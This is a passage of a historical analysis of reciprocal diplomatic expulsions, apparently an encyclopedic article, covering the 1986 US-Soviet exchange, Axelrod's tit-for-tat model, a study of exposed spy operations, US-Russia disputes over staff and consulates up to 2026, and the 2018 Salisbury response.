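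Parity now made it easier for the United States to stop the expulsions. Redman promised "equal and reciprocal restrictions" on the Soviet missions, so Washington could say it had responded without expelling anybody. The restrictions had little practical effect because the Soviet missions employed few Americans. Estimates ranged from Gerasimov's eight to the newspaper's ten, mostly translators.

Redman also said that his department had foreseen the withdrawal of the local staff. Another State Department official told *Time* that the Americans were "hoist with our own petard". Combs recalled that the embassy had received the warning but that nobody expected Moscow to go through with it, which accounts for both remarks.

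Gerasimov had offered a way out the day before, saying "Let us draw the line now" while warning that Moscow would answer any further American measures. Gorbachev's television speech that evening was harsh, but he said that his Reykjavik proposals for deep cuts in nuclear weapons still stood. By stopping, Washington accepted an unequal result. Moscow had expelled ten embassy and consulate officials to Washington's five, not counting the 50 removed for parity, and had also withdrawn the local staff. The Moscow embassy suffered, as Shultz had feared at the start.

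### The embassy without local staff

On 24 October the American ambassador, Arthur Hartman, drove himself to work. Later that day his wife served popcorn to Soviet generals at a reception while Marines washed the dishes. The counsellor for press and culture spent a day washing cars, and an assistant naval attaché unloaded supplies for the embassy shop.

Combs and his colleagues drew up a roster that covered everyone except the ambassador and himself, including the embassy doctor and the admiral in charge of the defence office. Each person spent one day every two weeks on manual work, cleaning toilets, carrying furniture or driving the children's school buses. Fresh milk and vegetables came by rail from Helsinki, and somebody had to unload each delivery at the station and again at the embassy. American navy construction workers, who were in Moscow for the new embassy building, helped with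 repairs. Combs said that morale was high at first but that the work "got tiresome after a while".

Combs thought that the social side of diplomacy suffered most, because diplomats had nobody to cook or serve at dinners, and that gathering and reporting information suffered less. Others had expected worse, including a former CIA official who told the Los Angeles Times that without Russian-speaking drivers "you couldn't get anything done". Redman predicted some change in the embassy's ability to monitor the country. Combs saw the results himself, but he was speaking 31 years later, and his memory was not reliable on every point. He said that Moscow had expelled no diplomats in the episode, when it had expelled ten, and he put the local staff at about 200.

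Combs's account of how the embassy coped also seems to conflict with the Soviet order. He recalled that the ban covered only Soviet citizens, so he immediately hired dependants of the Philippine embassy's staff. But Gerasimov had announced a ban on replacements from third countries, and Church reported that 30 to 40 third-country employees already working for the Americans might have to leave. Either Moscow did not enforce that part of the order strictly or Combs misremembered it.

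The worst of the disruption lasted a few months, through the winter of 1986–87, until the State Department hired workers in the United States and sent them over. Each accredited American cook or mechanic then took one of the 225 embassy places, so the embassy could keep fewer diplomats.

The Americans did gain some security. They had always assumed that the Soviet workers reported to the KGB, and Combs said that the United States had long accepted this to keep its own staff small. One administration official thought that Moscow had also lost a useful source in "Igor, the sweeper, always listening in the back of the room".

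The Soviet Union quietly met the three remaining deadlines for cutting staff at its missions to the United Nations, under an order it had called illegal in September. American missions in the Soviet Union did not employ local staff again until after the country collapsed.

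## What kept Cold War exchanges from growing

The exchanges of 1971, 1985 and 1986 all ended while both governments still had officials left to expel. Riehle writes that the Soviet Union "almost invariably" replied by expelling an equal number, although 1971 and 1983 were exceptions. If two governments followed that rule strictly, neither would ever have a reason to stop, so reciprocity alone cannot explain why the exchanges ended.

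### Two governments that copy each other

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) begins with questions such as how hard the United States should punish the Soviet Union for a hostile act. Axelrod wrote that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, carrying on as usual might have encouraged Moscow to try something else, while reducing cooperation might have set off retaliations that neither side could easily end.

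Axelrod studied the problem with a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each turn, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more in a single turn by defecting, but two players who defect do worse than two who cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can also reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

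Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play 200 turns against each other. The simplest of the fourteen entries, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates on the first turn and then copies the other player's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit-for-tat can never outscore the opponent it is playing, but it won by getting other programs to cooperate. Axelrod warned that a strategy's success depends on which others it meets. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the second contest.

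The table applies his points to Arvenia and Belmark, the invented states from the beginning. Expelling someone counts as defecting, and not expelling anyone counts as cooperating. Each state always copies the other's previous move, except that Arvenia expels someone without provocation in turn 2. In the version on the right, Arvenia also does not retaliate in turn 4 for Belmark's reply.

| Turn | Strict copying: Arvenia / Belmark | Points | One act of forgiveness: Arvenia / Belmark | Points |
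|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refrains / refrains | 3, 3 | refrains / refrains | 3, 3 |
| 2 | expels / refrains | 5, 0 | expels / refrains | 5, 0 |
| 3 | refrains / expels | 0, 5 | refrains / expels | 0, 5 |
| 4 | expels / refrains | 5, 0 | refrains / refrains | 3, 3 |
| 5 | refrains / expels | 0, 5 | refrains / refrains | 3, 3 |
| 6 | expels / refrains | 5, 0 | refrains / refrains | 3, 3 |
| 7 | refrains / expels | 0, 5 | refrains / refrains | 3, 3 |
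| Total | | 18, 18 | | 20, 20 |

If both states copy each other strictly, the expulsions alternate forever, and each state loses a point every two turns compared with mutual restraint. Forgiveness ends the cycle because Belmark is copying too, so once Arvenia has refrained in turns 3 and 4, Belmark has no expulsion to copy.

Strict copying can also end worse than the alternating defections in the table. One program in the first tournament, JOSS, played tit-for-tat but defected at random about one time in ten when its opponent had just cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, its first random defection started a similar alternating series. The second started another series on the turns when each program had been cooperating, so both defected on every turn from then on. They finished with 241 and 236 points, while steady cooperation would have given each 600.

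Axelrod concluded that most of the experts had been too unforgiving. A program that defected only after its opponent had defected twice in a row would have won the first tournament. He also suggested returning "only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat", so that a feud would gradually die down. Britain made a smaller reply of this kind in September 1985, when it expelled six more people after Moscow had expelled 25. In 1986 Washington escalated instead, answering five expulsions with 55.

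Forgiving players still needed to respond promptly to a defection. In a short version of the book, Axelrod recalled that he had expected the best players to be slow to anger, but the tournaments changed his mind. A player who lets defections pass teaches the other side that defecting works, and may eventually need a response so large that it causes more trouble. Foreign Office officials drew a similar lesson from 1971.

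### Where expulsions depart from the game

In Axelrod's game, a given move does the same harm to either player. Embassies differ in size and in what they depend on, so equal measures can harm one side more than the other, as the equal staff ceilings of 1986 did.

The game also allows only two moves, far fewer than a government has. A government can expel the people whose departure will hurt most, as Moscow did in 1985 when it expelled the British embassy's Russian speakers. A reply that expels an equal number of people can therefore still be an escalation. A government can also add other measures, such as Moscow's withdrawal of local staff in 1986.

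Tit-for-tat depends on both players agreeing who defected last. In 1985 Britain regarded Soviet spying as the first offence, so it saw its 25 expulsions as a reply and Moscow's 25 as a new provocation. For Moscow, the quarrel began with the British order. In the State Department's 1984 draft, quoted by Riehle, American officials similarly wrote that most of their expulsions since the 1950s rested on evidence of espionage, while Soviet ones were often retaliation. When both governments believe they are replying, each expects the other to let the matter drop. Axelrod saw the same problem in family feuds, where relatives may retaliate for decades until nobody remembers the original injury.

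Mutual restraint probably wasn't always better than mutual expulsion, either, because spies who aren't expelled can keep spying. Most British officials seem to have preferred the 1971 exchange, despite the losses to the Moscow embassy, to leaving the spies in place. If so, Britain was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual expulsion.

An embassy has a limited number of people to expel, so a government that removes its most important targets first, as Britain did in September 1985, gains less from each later list. Axelrod showed that cooperation should break down in a game with a known last turn, because neither player has a reason to cooperate in that turn, or therefore in the one before, and so on back to the start. Governments did not rush to empty each other's embassies, probably because they could send new staff and expected to deal with each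 other indefinitely.

### Why somebody stopped

Fear of losing its own intelligence officers probably did the most to restrain Moscow in 1971. The Danish government may have had a similar concern in 1985. Gordievsky had worked in Copenhagen, and after he escaped, Denmark's security service recommended expelling eleven KGB officers. The government let them stay. Its justice minister, Erik Ninn-Hansen, thought it wiser to watch and obstruct officers Denmark already knew, but the decision also protected Denmark's own people in Moscow.

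But this fear did not always stop governments. After the first American expulsions of September 1986, the State Department and the CIA reportedly worried that the United States could lose more than it gained by continuing. According to Riehle, President Reagan went ahead anyway, mostly for political reasons. One intelligence commentator later judged that the expulsions had produced "no net long-term gain to U.S. security".

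Matching numbers may have made it easier for governments to stop, because both sides could publicly claim that neither had won. Michael Binyon, a former diplomatic editor of *The Times*, argues that expulsions follow a recognised pattern meant to keep quarrels from escalating quickly into armed conflict (Binyon, in *Persona Non Grata*). But equal numbers did not make a government want to stop. In September 1985 Britain continued after each side had expelled 25 people and stopped only at 31, and the exchanges of 1971 and 1986 ended with very unequal numbers.

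Wider interests gave governments a stronger reason to limit these exchanges. In 1971 Moscow wanted a conference on European security, and in October 1986 both superpowers wanted to return to arms control after Reykjavik. But wider interests also pushed leaders towards retaliation. At the Politburo meeting of 22 October, Gorbachev said that the American action could not go unanswered. He argued that if Washington spoke to the Soviet Union in this way, one could imagine how it would treat other countries. Both concerns fit his response, which was to retaliate but leave his arms proposals on the table.

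Every exchange that ends does so with one side choosing not to retaliate, so the remaining explanation, that one side chose to stop, describes the ending without explaining it. No government was consistently more willing to stop. Britain left the final Soviet measure unanswered in 1971 and September 1985, the Soviet Union left the final British measure unanswered in April 1985, and the United States stopped expelling people in October 1986.

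These governments all had little to gain from another round of expulsions. Britain had already removed the officers it most wanted out, and Washington had set its new ceilings. Each could tell its public that it had succeeded, and continuing would have harmed its embassy. This seems a better general explanation than a rule of reciprocity, though it rests on a handful of cases and on leaders' own accounts of why they stopped.

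Governments can also forgive each other much later. A former American diplomat recalls in Diplomatic Academy's *Diplomatic Chess or Checkers* that President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela withdrew his expulsion of the American ambassador, Patrick Duddy, after a year. In response, Washington let Venezuela's ambassador return. The two moves resemble the right-hand side of the table, but expulsions intensified under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro.

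### Expelling for an audience at home

Researchers have studied expulsions more systematically in the region that includes Venezuela. In *You're Out! Explaining Non-Criminal Diplomatic Expulsion* (2018), Anthony Jordan asks why governments expel officials who have not committed ordinary crimes. Some leaders publicize expulsions widely when they don't have to, and Jordan takes this as a sign that expulsions are useful to them at home.

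His main cases are left-wing populist presidents in Latin America and their dealings with the United States. A powerful state can threaten a weaker one with military or economic measures, so it needs expulsions less. The weaker state lacks those options but can always expel a diplomat, and it loses little when the stronger state expels one in return. For presidents who had campaigned against the United States, expulsion was a fairly safe way to act on what they had said.

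Jordan and Tuman (2018) tested related ideas statistically in *Explaining Expulsions of U.S. Diplomatic Personnel from Latin America, 1991–2016*, counting cases in which a Latin American government was the first to expel an American in a given year. Radical left-wing populists did so more often, and expulsions rose in presidential election years. Earlier retaliatory expulsions had no effect, so past retaliation in this region seems neither to have deterred nor provoked new expulsions. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments copy each other's last move.

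In a study of one region after the Cold War, countries that exported more oil to the United States also expelled more Americans. The study's explanation is that neither side wanted a diplomatic quarrel to grow into an economic conflict, which would make expulsion a way to show anger without endangering trade. The statistics cannot confirm that motive.

Jordan's point about publicity fits Britain and the United States better than his argument about weak states, which does not explain why they started the large exchanges of the 1980s. Thatcher wanted a blunt statement, and Reagan had political reasons for continuing. A leader who expels officials partly to impress voters will find it harder to ignore the other side's reply, but may also be satisfied once voters have seen a firm response.

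### What exposed operations did to relations

The broadest evidence on how far spy scandals spread comes from Harvard's Belfer Center. Taylor (2025), in *Bilateral consequences of compromised intelligence operations, 1985-2020*, collected 176 exposed operations by 28 countries and analysed 174 of them. Chris Taylor, a former Australian national security official, included violence, sabotage and political interference as well as spying. For each operation he recorded seven possible influences:

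- how powerful the two countries were in relation to each other
- how well they had got on before
- how much publicity the case received
- how egregious the operation was
- whether it came to light at a sensitive time
- how the accused government responded
- whether the target was especially sensitive to that country or to spying

He then rated the damage to relations on a five-step scale, partly by the number of expulsions.

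| Damage to relations | Typical expulsions | Typical recovery | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Immediate | 148, together with minor |
| Minor | A few people, usually those directly involved | Days or weeks | |
| Significant | People beyond those directly involved | Months | 16 |
| Critical | Scores or hundreds, with buildings closed | Years | 10 |
| Catastrophic | Not specified; alliances change or war breaks out | More than five years | 0 |

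Only 15 per cent of the cases did more than minor damage. Of the cases involving the ordinary use of human agents, over 98 per cent had minor or negligible consequences, and none had critical ones.

Egregiousness was the influence most closely linked to damage. Taylor rated an operation as more egregious if it involved violence or destruction, targeted a national leader or broke some other strong norm, such as by using the identity of a dead child. Eight of the ten critical cases were of this kind, compared with 9 per cent of the cases with minor or negligible consequences. One was France's sinking of the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, which killed a man. In another, documents leaked by the American contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that Australia had targeted the phones of Indonesia's president and his wife. The case file published by the Belfer Center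 records a prolonged suspension of security cooperation.

Taylor found that the balance of power made little difference. Exposure did more than minor damage in 15.7 per cent of cases with a weaker target and 10.3 per cent of those with a stronger one. A sensitive moment sometimes made things worse, but it could also give both governments a reason to play the matter down, as in 2007, when Germany's chancellor was visiting Beijing. This somewhat supports the view that summits restrain retaliation.

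Other findings are less certain. Taylor calls denial dangerous because governments had denied responsibility in 68 per cent of the serious cases and 41 per cent of the others, but governments may deny more often when the accusation is worse. He also says that spying on adversaries did less damage than spying on neutral countries, but his figures for serious consequences are 12.5 per cent for adversaries and 6.4 per cent for neutrals.

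Taylor acknowledges several limits. He could study only public cases, although governments often settle such matters privately or ignore them. If the hidden cases were mostly mild, serious damage is even rarer than he found. Relying on public cases probably also makes electronic spying look more dangerous than it is, because the public seldom hears of minor ones. His list is only a sample. He judged in hindsight how egregious each operation was, so knowing that one had serious consequences may have made it look worse to him. In his summary for The Strategist, *Not so risky after all* (2025), he adds that he did not count lost intelligence or danger to the people involved.

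He later applied the same method to six cases from after April 2020 and concluded that they confirmed his findings. The Chinese balloon that crossed North America in 2023 fits poorly, though, because he rated its egregiousness as neutral but its consequences as significant.

The study is consistent with the recovery of relations after the exchanges of 1985 and 1986, both of which began with ordinary spying and killed nobody. But Taylor excluded Cold War cases between the Soviet Union and the United States, so his data do not include the 1986 exchange. Britain's expulsion of 105 people in 1971 was also a response to ordinary spying, yet its size alone would rank it as critical on his scale. However, he rated the exposure of individual operations, whereas Britain was responding to a presence that had built up over years. His figures also cannot show whether a larger expulsion makes a quarrel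 worse, because the number of expulsions is part of his measure of damage.

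## The United States and Russia, 2001 to 2021

After 1986 Washington and Moscow went back to small exchanges of expulsions. Kaplan's *Tit-for-Tat Diplomacy* lists no case from 1989 to 1999 in which either country had more than two people expelled at a time. In 1994 the Clinton administration expelled the man it believed to be the Russian intelligence chief in Washington, and Moscow expelled one senior American diplomat. In December 1999 Russia expelled an American diplomat whom it accused of trying to obtain military secrets, and the United States expelled a Russian diplomat whom it linked to a listening device in a State Department conference room.

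The United States and Russia resumed mass expulsions in 2001, and that exchange ended without a lasting dispute. The next one began in 2016, and ten years later the two governments were still negotiating over its effects.

### Robert Hanssen and the expulsions of 2001

On 18 February 2001 the FBI arrested Robert Hanssen, one of its agents, in a Virginia park where he had allegedly tried to leave secret material for his Russian handlers. A grand jury charged him with spying for Moscow for more than fifteen years. He pleaded guilty in July under a deal that spared him the death penalty, according to *Expulsion of Russian Diplomats Related to Hanssen Case* (2001), a note published by the American Society of International Law.

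President George W. Bush discussed possible responses with his advisers almost as soon as he heard of the arrest and approved their recommendation in mid-March, according to his spokesman, Ari Fleischer (The White House, *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer*, 2001). On 21 March the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Russian ambassador of the decision.

The order covered two groups. The U.S. State Department declared four officials persona non grata because they were implicated in the Hanssen case, according to its *Expulsion of Russian Intelligence Officers* (2001). It also asked Russia to deal with "longstanding concerns" about the number of its intelligence officers in the United States. A senior official told ABC News that this meant 46 more departures by 1 July (*U.S. Expels 50 Russian Diplomats*). The official also said that two other Russians involved with Hanssen had already left,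 which probably explains why the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders 50 Diplomats From Russia to Leave* (2001) put the first group at six.

The Reagan administration had similarly divided its 1986 order between five accused officials and 50 others whose posts it abolished. The Bush administration was more discreet, giving the larger group more than three months to leave and never announcing their number. When a reporter told Fleischer that figures of 51 and 56 were circulating, he refused to confirm either.

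Reporters also asked why Bush had acted when he did, since American officials had been complaining about the Russian presence for at least two or three years. Fleischer gave no clear answer. The most likely explanation is that Hanssen's arrest gave the president a public reason to act on an old grievance, much as Oleg Lyalin's defection had for British ministers in 1971.

One reporter cited a Russian official who had threatened to remove hundreds of Americans in retaliation and had pointed out that American diplomats in Moscow far outnumbered Russian ones in Washington. Instead, Moscow copied the American order and, like Washington, made only part of it public. On 23 March it announced the expulsion of four Americans. It told Washington privately that another 46 had to leave by 1 July, according to American officials quoted in Al Bawaba's *US Says Russia to Expel 50 American Diplomats in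 Spy Row*. If the Russian official was right about the numbers, the United States lost a smaller share of its staff than Russia had.

Bush and Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, held a friendly summit that June and agreed to resume high-level defence contacts. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reported days later that 46 diplomats on each side were still preparing to leave. Both governments carried out their expulsion orders in full, and neither expelled more diplomats in response.

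### Thirty-five officials and two compounds, December 2016

On 29 December 2016, three weeks before he left office, President Barack Obama expelled 35 Russian officials from the embassy in Washington and the consulate in San Francisco to punish Russia for interfering in that year's election. The officials and their families had 72 hours to leave the country. From noon the next day, the United States also denied Russia access to two compounds it owned in Maryland and New York, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016). One scholarly article wrongly dates the expulsions to January 2016, ten months before the election.

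In *Statement on United States Actions in Response to Malicious Cyber Activity*, Obama (2016) gave two reasons for acting. His government had concluded in October that Russia was stealing and releasing data to interfere with the election, and Russian security services and police had been harassing American diplomats in Moscow.

The White House fact sheet tied each measure to one of these grounds. Obama sanctioned two Russian intelligence services, the GRU and the FSB, along with four GRU officers and three companies, in response to the hacking. The fact sheet listed the expulsions and the closing of the compounds as responses to harassment. Obama blurred the distinction by calling the 35 people expelled "Russian intelligence operatives" and saying that Russia had used the compounds for intelligence work. CSIS describes the expulsions simply as a response to election interference.

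Neither document explains how Obama chose among his options, but together they suggest some practical reasons for expulsion. The people he held responsible for the hacking were in Russia, beyond the reach of American police, and the White House did not claim that any of the 35 had taken part in it. The sanctions order he had signed in 2015 covered attacks on infrastructure, the disruption of networks and theft for profit, but not interference in elections, so he had to amend it first. Expulsion needed no new authority and no published evidence. CSIS adds that NATO governments in these years were looking for ways to punish Russia that went beyond sanctions but stopped short of force, and that expulsion seemed fairly safe, with few drawbacks.

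Harassment of diplomats was also a better match for expulsion than the stolen emails were. Harassment and expulsion both concern how a host treats another state's officials, so Russia could expect trouble for its diplomats in Washington if it mistreated American ones in Moscow. There is no comparable basis for equating stolen emails with the expulsion of 35 officials. Outsiders cannot judge whether the whole response was proportionate, because Obama promised further steps, "some of which will not be publicized."

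### Putin's seven-month delay

Putin did not reply by expelling 35 Americans, although Moscow had matched the American order within two days in 2001. Donald Trump, who had said he wanted better relations with Russia, was about to take office. Meduza's *Russia imposes sanctions on U.S. diplomats after waiting six months in vain* (2017) attributes the delay to hope that relations would improve under him. Waiting had little downside for Moscow, because Obama's order had already taken effect and a new president would find it easier to return the compounds if Russia had not just expelled 35 American diplomats.

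This was the forgiving move in Axelrod's terms. But his game has two players who each make their own choices, and the US president did not control Congress. In July 2017 Congress overwhelmingly approved new sanctions, partly over the election interference and partly over Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Trump said he would sign the bill.

On 28 July 2017 Russia's foreign ministry ordered the United States to cut its staff in the country to 455 by 1 September. It also barred the embassy from a storage site in Moscow and a summer house on the edge of the city. The ministry presented all this as a reply to new US sanctions, but the choice of two properties, the same number Obama had closed in December 2016, suggests that it was also responding to his measures.

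According to JURIST's *Russia foreign ministry orders diplomat reduction ahead of US sanctions* (2017), the ministry argued that the earlier American expulsions had violated the Vienna Convention because they were politically motivated. The argument is weak because Article 9 lets a host remove diplomats without giving a reason.

### What the number 755 counted

Two days after the order, Putin said the cut was 755 people, a figure that Radio Farda's *Cold War Archive* repeats. Adding the 455 who could stay implies that the American missions had employed about 1,210 people and had to lose 62 per cent of them. A reply equal in size to Obama's order would have removed about 3 per cent.

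Some reports, including one by the American public radio station KBIA (2017), called this the expulsion of 755 diplomats and staff. That is misleading, because the order limited the number of posts and did not name anyone. Washington could meet much of the limit by dismissing the Russian drivers, clerks and guards it employed, who could not be expelled from their own country. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that the missions would dismiss about 700 staff by the deadline. At the time of the order, *Meduza* noted that nobody yet knew how many Americans would have to leave.

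Moscow had borrowed the idea of equal numbers from Washington, which had imposed it on the Soviet missions in 1986. The foreign ministry asked for "exact parity" between the two countries' staff, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Orders U.S. Embassy Staff Cuts in Sanctions Retaliation*. The ministry said Russia had 455 people in the United States, a total that presumably already excluded the 35 expelled.

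The 1986 ceilings had excluded local staff, but in 2017 Moscow set a limit on everyone the American missions employed. The United States was again hiring many of its support staff locally, so the burden of the new limit fell almost entirely on the American side. Moscow's claim of parity was true of the totals, but it left out that the two countries staffed their missions differently and that Washington had not been breaking any agreement by having more people.

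### Closing consulates for the sake of parity

The United States complied with the order, then responded on 31 August by giving Russia two days to close its consulate general in San Francisco, an annex to its embassy in Washington and a consular annex in New York. According to Reuters' *U.S. Orders Russia to Close Consulates* (2017), the State Department called the Russian cut "unwarranted" and said it was acting "in the spirit of parity invoked by the Russians".

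Washington counted consulates instead. Its spokeswoman, Heather Nauert, pointed out that each country would now have three in the other, as Daily Sabah (2017) reported. She was correct too. Russia had previously had four consulates to America's three, just as the United States had had more staff. Each government demanded equality only on the measure where the other had been ahead.

In 2018, the United States expelled 60 Russians over the Salisbury poisoning and closed the Russian consulate in Seattle. Russia closed the American consulate in St Petersburg in response, which left each country with two consulates in the other.

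| Step | What became equal | Who lost by it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017: Moscow limits American staff to 455 | Total employees | The United States, which lost about 755 posts |
| August 2017: Washington closes San Francisco and two annexes | Consulates, at three each | Russia, which lost three sites |
| 2018: Washington closes Seattle and Moscow closes St Petersburg | Consulates, at two each | Both, by one consulate |
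| 2021: Moscow bans local staff | Each mission relies on people from home | The United States, which had relied on local workers |

The United States later closed its other two consulates, in Vladivostok and Yekaterinburg. According to CSIS, they had to close because American staff could not get new visas to return to Russia. Moscow did not order these closures directly, as it had in St Petersburg. Since 2020 the Moscow embassy has been the only American mission in the country, according to *Посольство США в России остается рекордное время без посла*, an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant on the embassy's lack of an ambassador. Russia still has consulates in the United States, so the two countries no longer have equal numbers of consulates, as they did in 2017 and 2018. By Nauert's standard Washington could now ask Russia to close the rest, but doing so would not reopen any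 American consulate.

### Ten expulsions and the ban on local staff, 2021

In April 2021 President Joe Biden's administration expelled ten Russian officials in response to interference in the 2020 election and the SolarWinds hack, in which, according to Washington, Russian intelligence entered American government networks through a software company's updates. The United States had expelled 35 Russians in 2016 and 60 in 2018. The three expulsions total 105, which agrees with the CSIS figure of more than 100 in five years.

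Moscow expelled Americans in return. In May it also declared the United States an "unfriendly country", a status that barred the US embassy from hiring Russians. On 2 June it signalled that it would end a 1992 agreement that let each country's diplomats travel freely in the other.

Gorbachev's Politburo had found in 1986 that withdrawing local staff hurt the Americans far more than expelling diplomats, and they were still vulnerable to this 35 years later. The ban on hiring local staff also made the staff limit more restrictive, because an embassy that could not hire a Russian driver or visa clerk had to bring one from home, who needed a visa and counted toward the limit.

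The United States had its own way of removing officials without expelling them, which was to let their visas run out. By August 2021 more than 60 employees of the Russian embassy and consulates were waiting, with their families, for visa extensions. The United States was not issuing visas to their replacements either, according to Kommersant's *Посол России уточнил темы будущей встречи с США «по раздражителям в отношениях»*, an article about the agenda for talks in 2026. Unlike a declaration under Article 9, an expired visa requires no notice and gives the other side no number to match. It is therefore hard to say how many officials each country lost in these years, and a count of formal expulsions understates the total.

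### What the missions stopped doing

Visa services were affected first. On 21 August 2017, before Moscow's deadline, the American embassy suspended nonimmigrant visas, which are issued to tourists, students and business travellers, for eight days. It also stopped visa work at the three consulates indefinitely, according to BAL, an American immigration law firm. A Russian in Vladivostok who wanted to visit the United States had to travel to Moscow to apply.

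The 2021 measures nearly ended consular services at the embassy. CSIS reported that it could offer only emergency help to American citizens and immigrant visas in life-or-death cases. In 2025 the State Department advised Russians to apply for nonimmigrant visas in Poland or Kazakhstan, while those who wanted to emigrate had to interview in Warsaw. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Suspends Immigrant Visa Processing for 75 Countries, Including Russia* (2026) describes this system and the suspension that followed in January 2026. The suspension was an immigration measure unrelated to the embassy dispute, but it also closed the Warsaw route.

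Americans can still get Russian visas at Russian missions in the United States. Before the 2026 football World Cup, Russia's foreign ministry called the arrangement discriminatory and asked Washington to resume visa services in Russia, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow calls on Washington to open US visa centers in Russia*. Moscow's complaint is hard to take at face value, since its own staff limit and hiring ban were among the reasons the US embassy had stopped issuing visas to Russians.

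The loss of political reporting is harder to measure. With no consulates and no free travel, American diplomats see little of Russia outside Moscow. CSIS thought the Kremlin might welcome this because it reduced Western influence in Russia. But CSIS also warned that two governments with few people in each other's capitals are more likely to misread each other.

Lynne Tracy, the American ambassador from 2023 to 2025, later told the BBC that Moscow was probably the hardest posting of her career, although she had earlier survived an assassination attempt in Pakistan. She blamed constant pressure from Russian counter-intelligence, according to *Izolace, dohled na každém kroku. Západní diplomaté líčí rostoucí tíseň v Moskvě*, a Czech report by iDNES.cz on the interview. Academics and artists who would once have welcomed contact with Western diplomats now avoid them because the authorities watch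 who comes to the embassies. Extra staff would not solve that problem, so even at its old size, the embassy would probably learn less than it did before 2016.

### The two missions in 2025 and 2026

By early 2025 both countries had reduced their missions to what Bloomberg Government's *Lavrov Says Russia, US to Hold Talks in Turkey on Thursday* (2025) calls "skeleton crews". Trump had returned to office and reopened contacts with Moscow, and the two governments agreed to negotiate over embassy issues, which diplomats call "irritants", separately from the war in Ukraine.

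American and Russian delegations met in Istanbul on 27 February 2025. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the Americans wanted stable staff numbers and access to banks and contractors. Russia's foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed on steps to keep both countries' missions financed. Without such steps, sanctions and counter-measures could leave an embassy unable to pay its bills.

At a second round on 10 April the Americans again brought up the ban on local employees, and the two sides moved towards a formal agreement on banking, according to the Kyiv Post. The third round did not take place as planned. In June the Kremlin adviser Yuri Ushakov complained that Washington was not ready to remove the obstacles. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the delay was allegedly over Russia's wish to hold the meeting in Moscow. The Kyiv Post also reported that the American embassy told Russian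 media that autumn that the talks were frozen. Diplomats had met again by December but left the main issues unresolved, according to Reuters' *Russia and US discussed 'irritants' in relationship, key issues unresolved, Interfax reports* (2025).

In June 2026 the Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the United States was issuing visas to official Russian delegations and that American officials had begun to visit Russia. But he reported no progress on direct flights or on Russia's confiscated buildings, according to Govorit Moskva's *В МИДе сообщили о наличии подвижек в выдаче виз США дипломатам РФ* (2026).

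The buildings have become Russia's main demand, but Russian officials count them differently. In November 2026 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, spoke of five properties seized by Obama, according to TASS's *Talks with US on removing annoyances are proceeding 'at sluggish pace'*. Obama closed two. The other three were probably the San Francisco consulate and the two annexes, which Trump's administration closed in 2017. Adding Seattle makes six, the figure that the Russian ambassador in Washington, Alexander Darchiev, used in September 2026. *Kommersant* counted seven. Blaming only Obama, who left office almost ten years earlier, may be convenient for Moscow while it is negotiating with Trump.

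Lavrov also complained that diplomats could not travel more than 25 miles from the capital. That limit results partly from Moscow's own decision in 2021 to abandon the agreement on free travel.

By late 2026, both embassies were without an ambassador. Tracy left Moscow in June 2025, and by September 2026 Washington had gone longer without an ambassador there than at any time since relations began in 1933, by *Kommersant*'s count. Neglect may explain this better than hostility, since 101 of the 196 American embassies had no ambassador. The Russian foreign ministry announced Darchiev's death on 11 November, The Moscow Times reported in *Russia's Ambassador to the United States Dies at 66* (2026).

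That month, Lavrov said the talks were moving slowly even though he reminded US Secretary of State Marco Rubio of them at every meeting. On 25 November Ryabkov promised another round before the end of the year, according to Interfax's *РФ и США планируют новый раунд переговоров по "раздражителям" до конца года* (2026).

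## Allies expel together: Salisbury in 2018 and Vrbětice in 2021

After France expelled Soviet officers in 1983, some of its allies did too, but each accused the officers it expelled of stealing technology. In March 2018, 28 governments and NATO expelled Russian officials over an attack in another country, Britain. Three years later the Czech Republic asked for similar help, and five allies expelled a total of eight Russians.

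### The British ultimatum and the 23

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in Salisbury, England. Skripal had been a colonel in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and had spied for Britain. Scientists at Porton Down, the British government's defence laboratory, identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed.

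On 12 March, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that the only two plausible explanations were that the Russian state had carried out the attack or that it had lost control of the poison (*PM Commons statement on Salisbury incident*, 2018). She gave Moscow until the end of the next day to say which. Either answer would have been damaging, since losing control of a Novichok implied that Russia had kept a banned weapon. The Russian embassy said that Moscow would not respond until it received a sample, according to Riegert, reporting for the German broadcaster DW.

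On 14 March May gave 23 Russian diplomats a week to leave. In her *PM Commons Statement on Salisbury incident response* (2018), she called them undeclared intelligence officers, meaning Moscow had not told Britain about their intelligence role. Britain had expelled only four diplomats after the murder of Alexander Litvinenko, another former Russian officer, in London in 2006. May also suspended high-level contacts and kept ministers and the royal family away from that summer's football World Cup in Russia. Her national security adviser, Mark Sedwill, told The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, that Britain had spared declared officers, such as the London chief of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

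Three days later Russia matched Britain's number by expelling 23 Britons. It also closed the British consulate in St Petersburg and shut down the British Council, which promotes British culture abroad, in Russia. May's officials drew up further options, according to Bloomberg's *May Is Said to Tell Allies to Beware Russia, Expel Putin's Spies* (2018), but she asked other governments to expel Russians instead of ordering a second British expulsion. This enlarged the response without giving Moscow another British expulsion to match.

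Despite the allies' action, Russia ordered Britain on 30 March to cut its mission to the size of the Russian one in London. Britain had to withdraw another 27 people, bringing its total to about 50, after expelling 23 Russians.

### How Britain persuaded its allies

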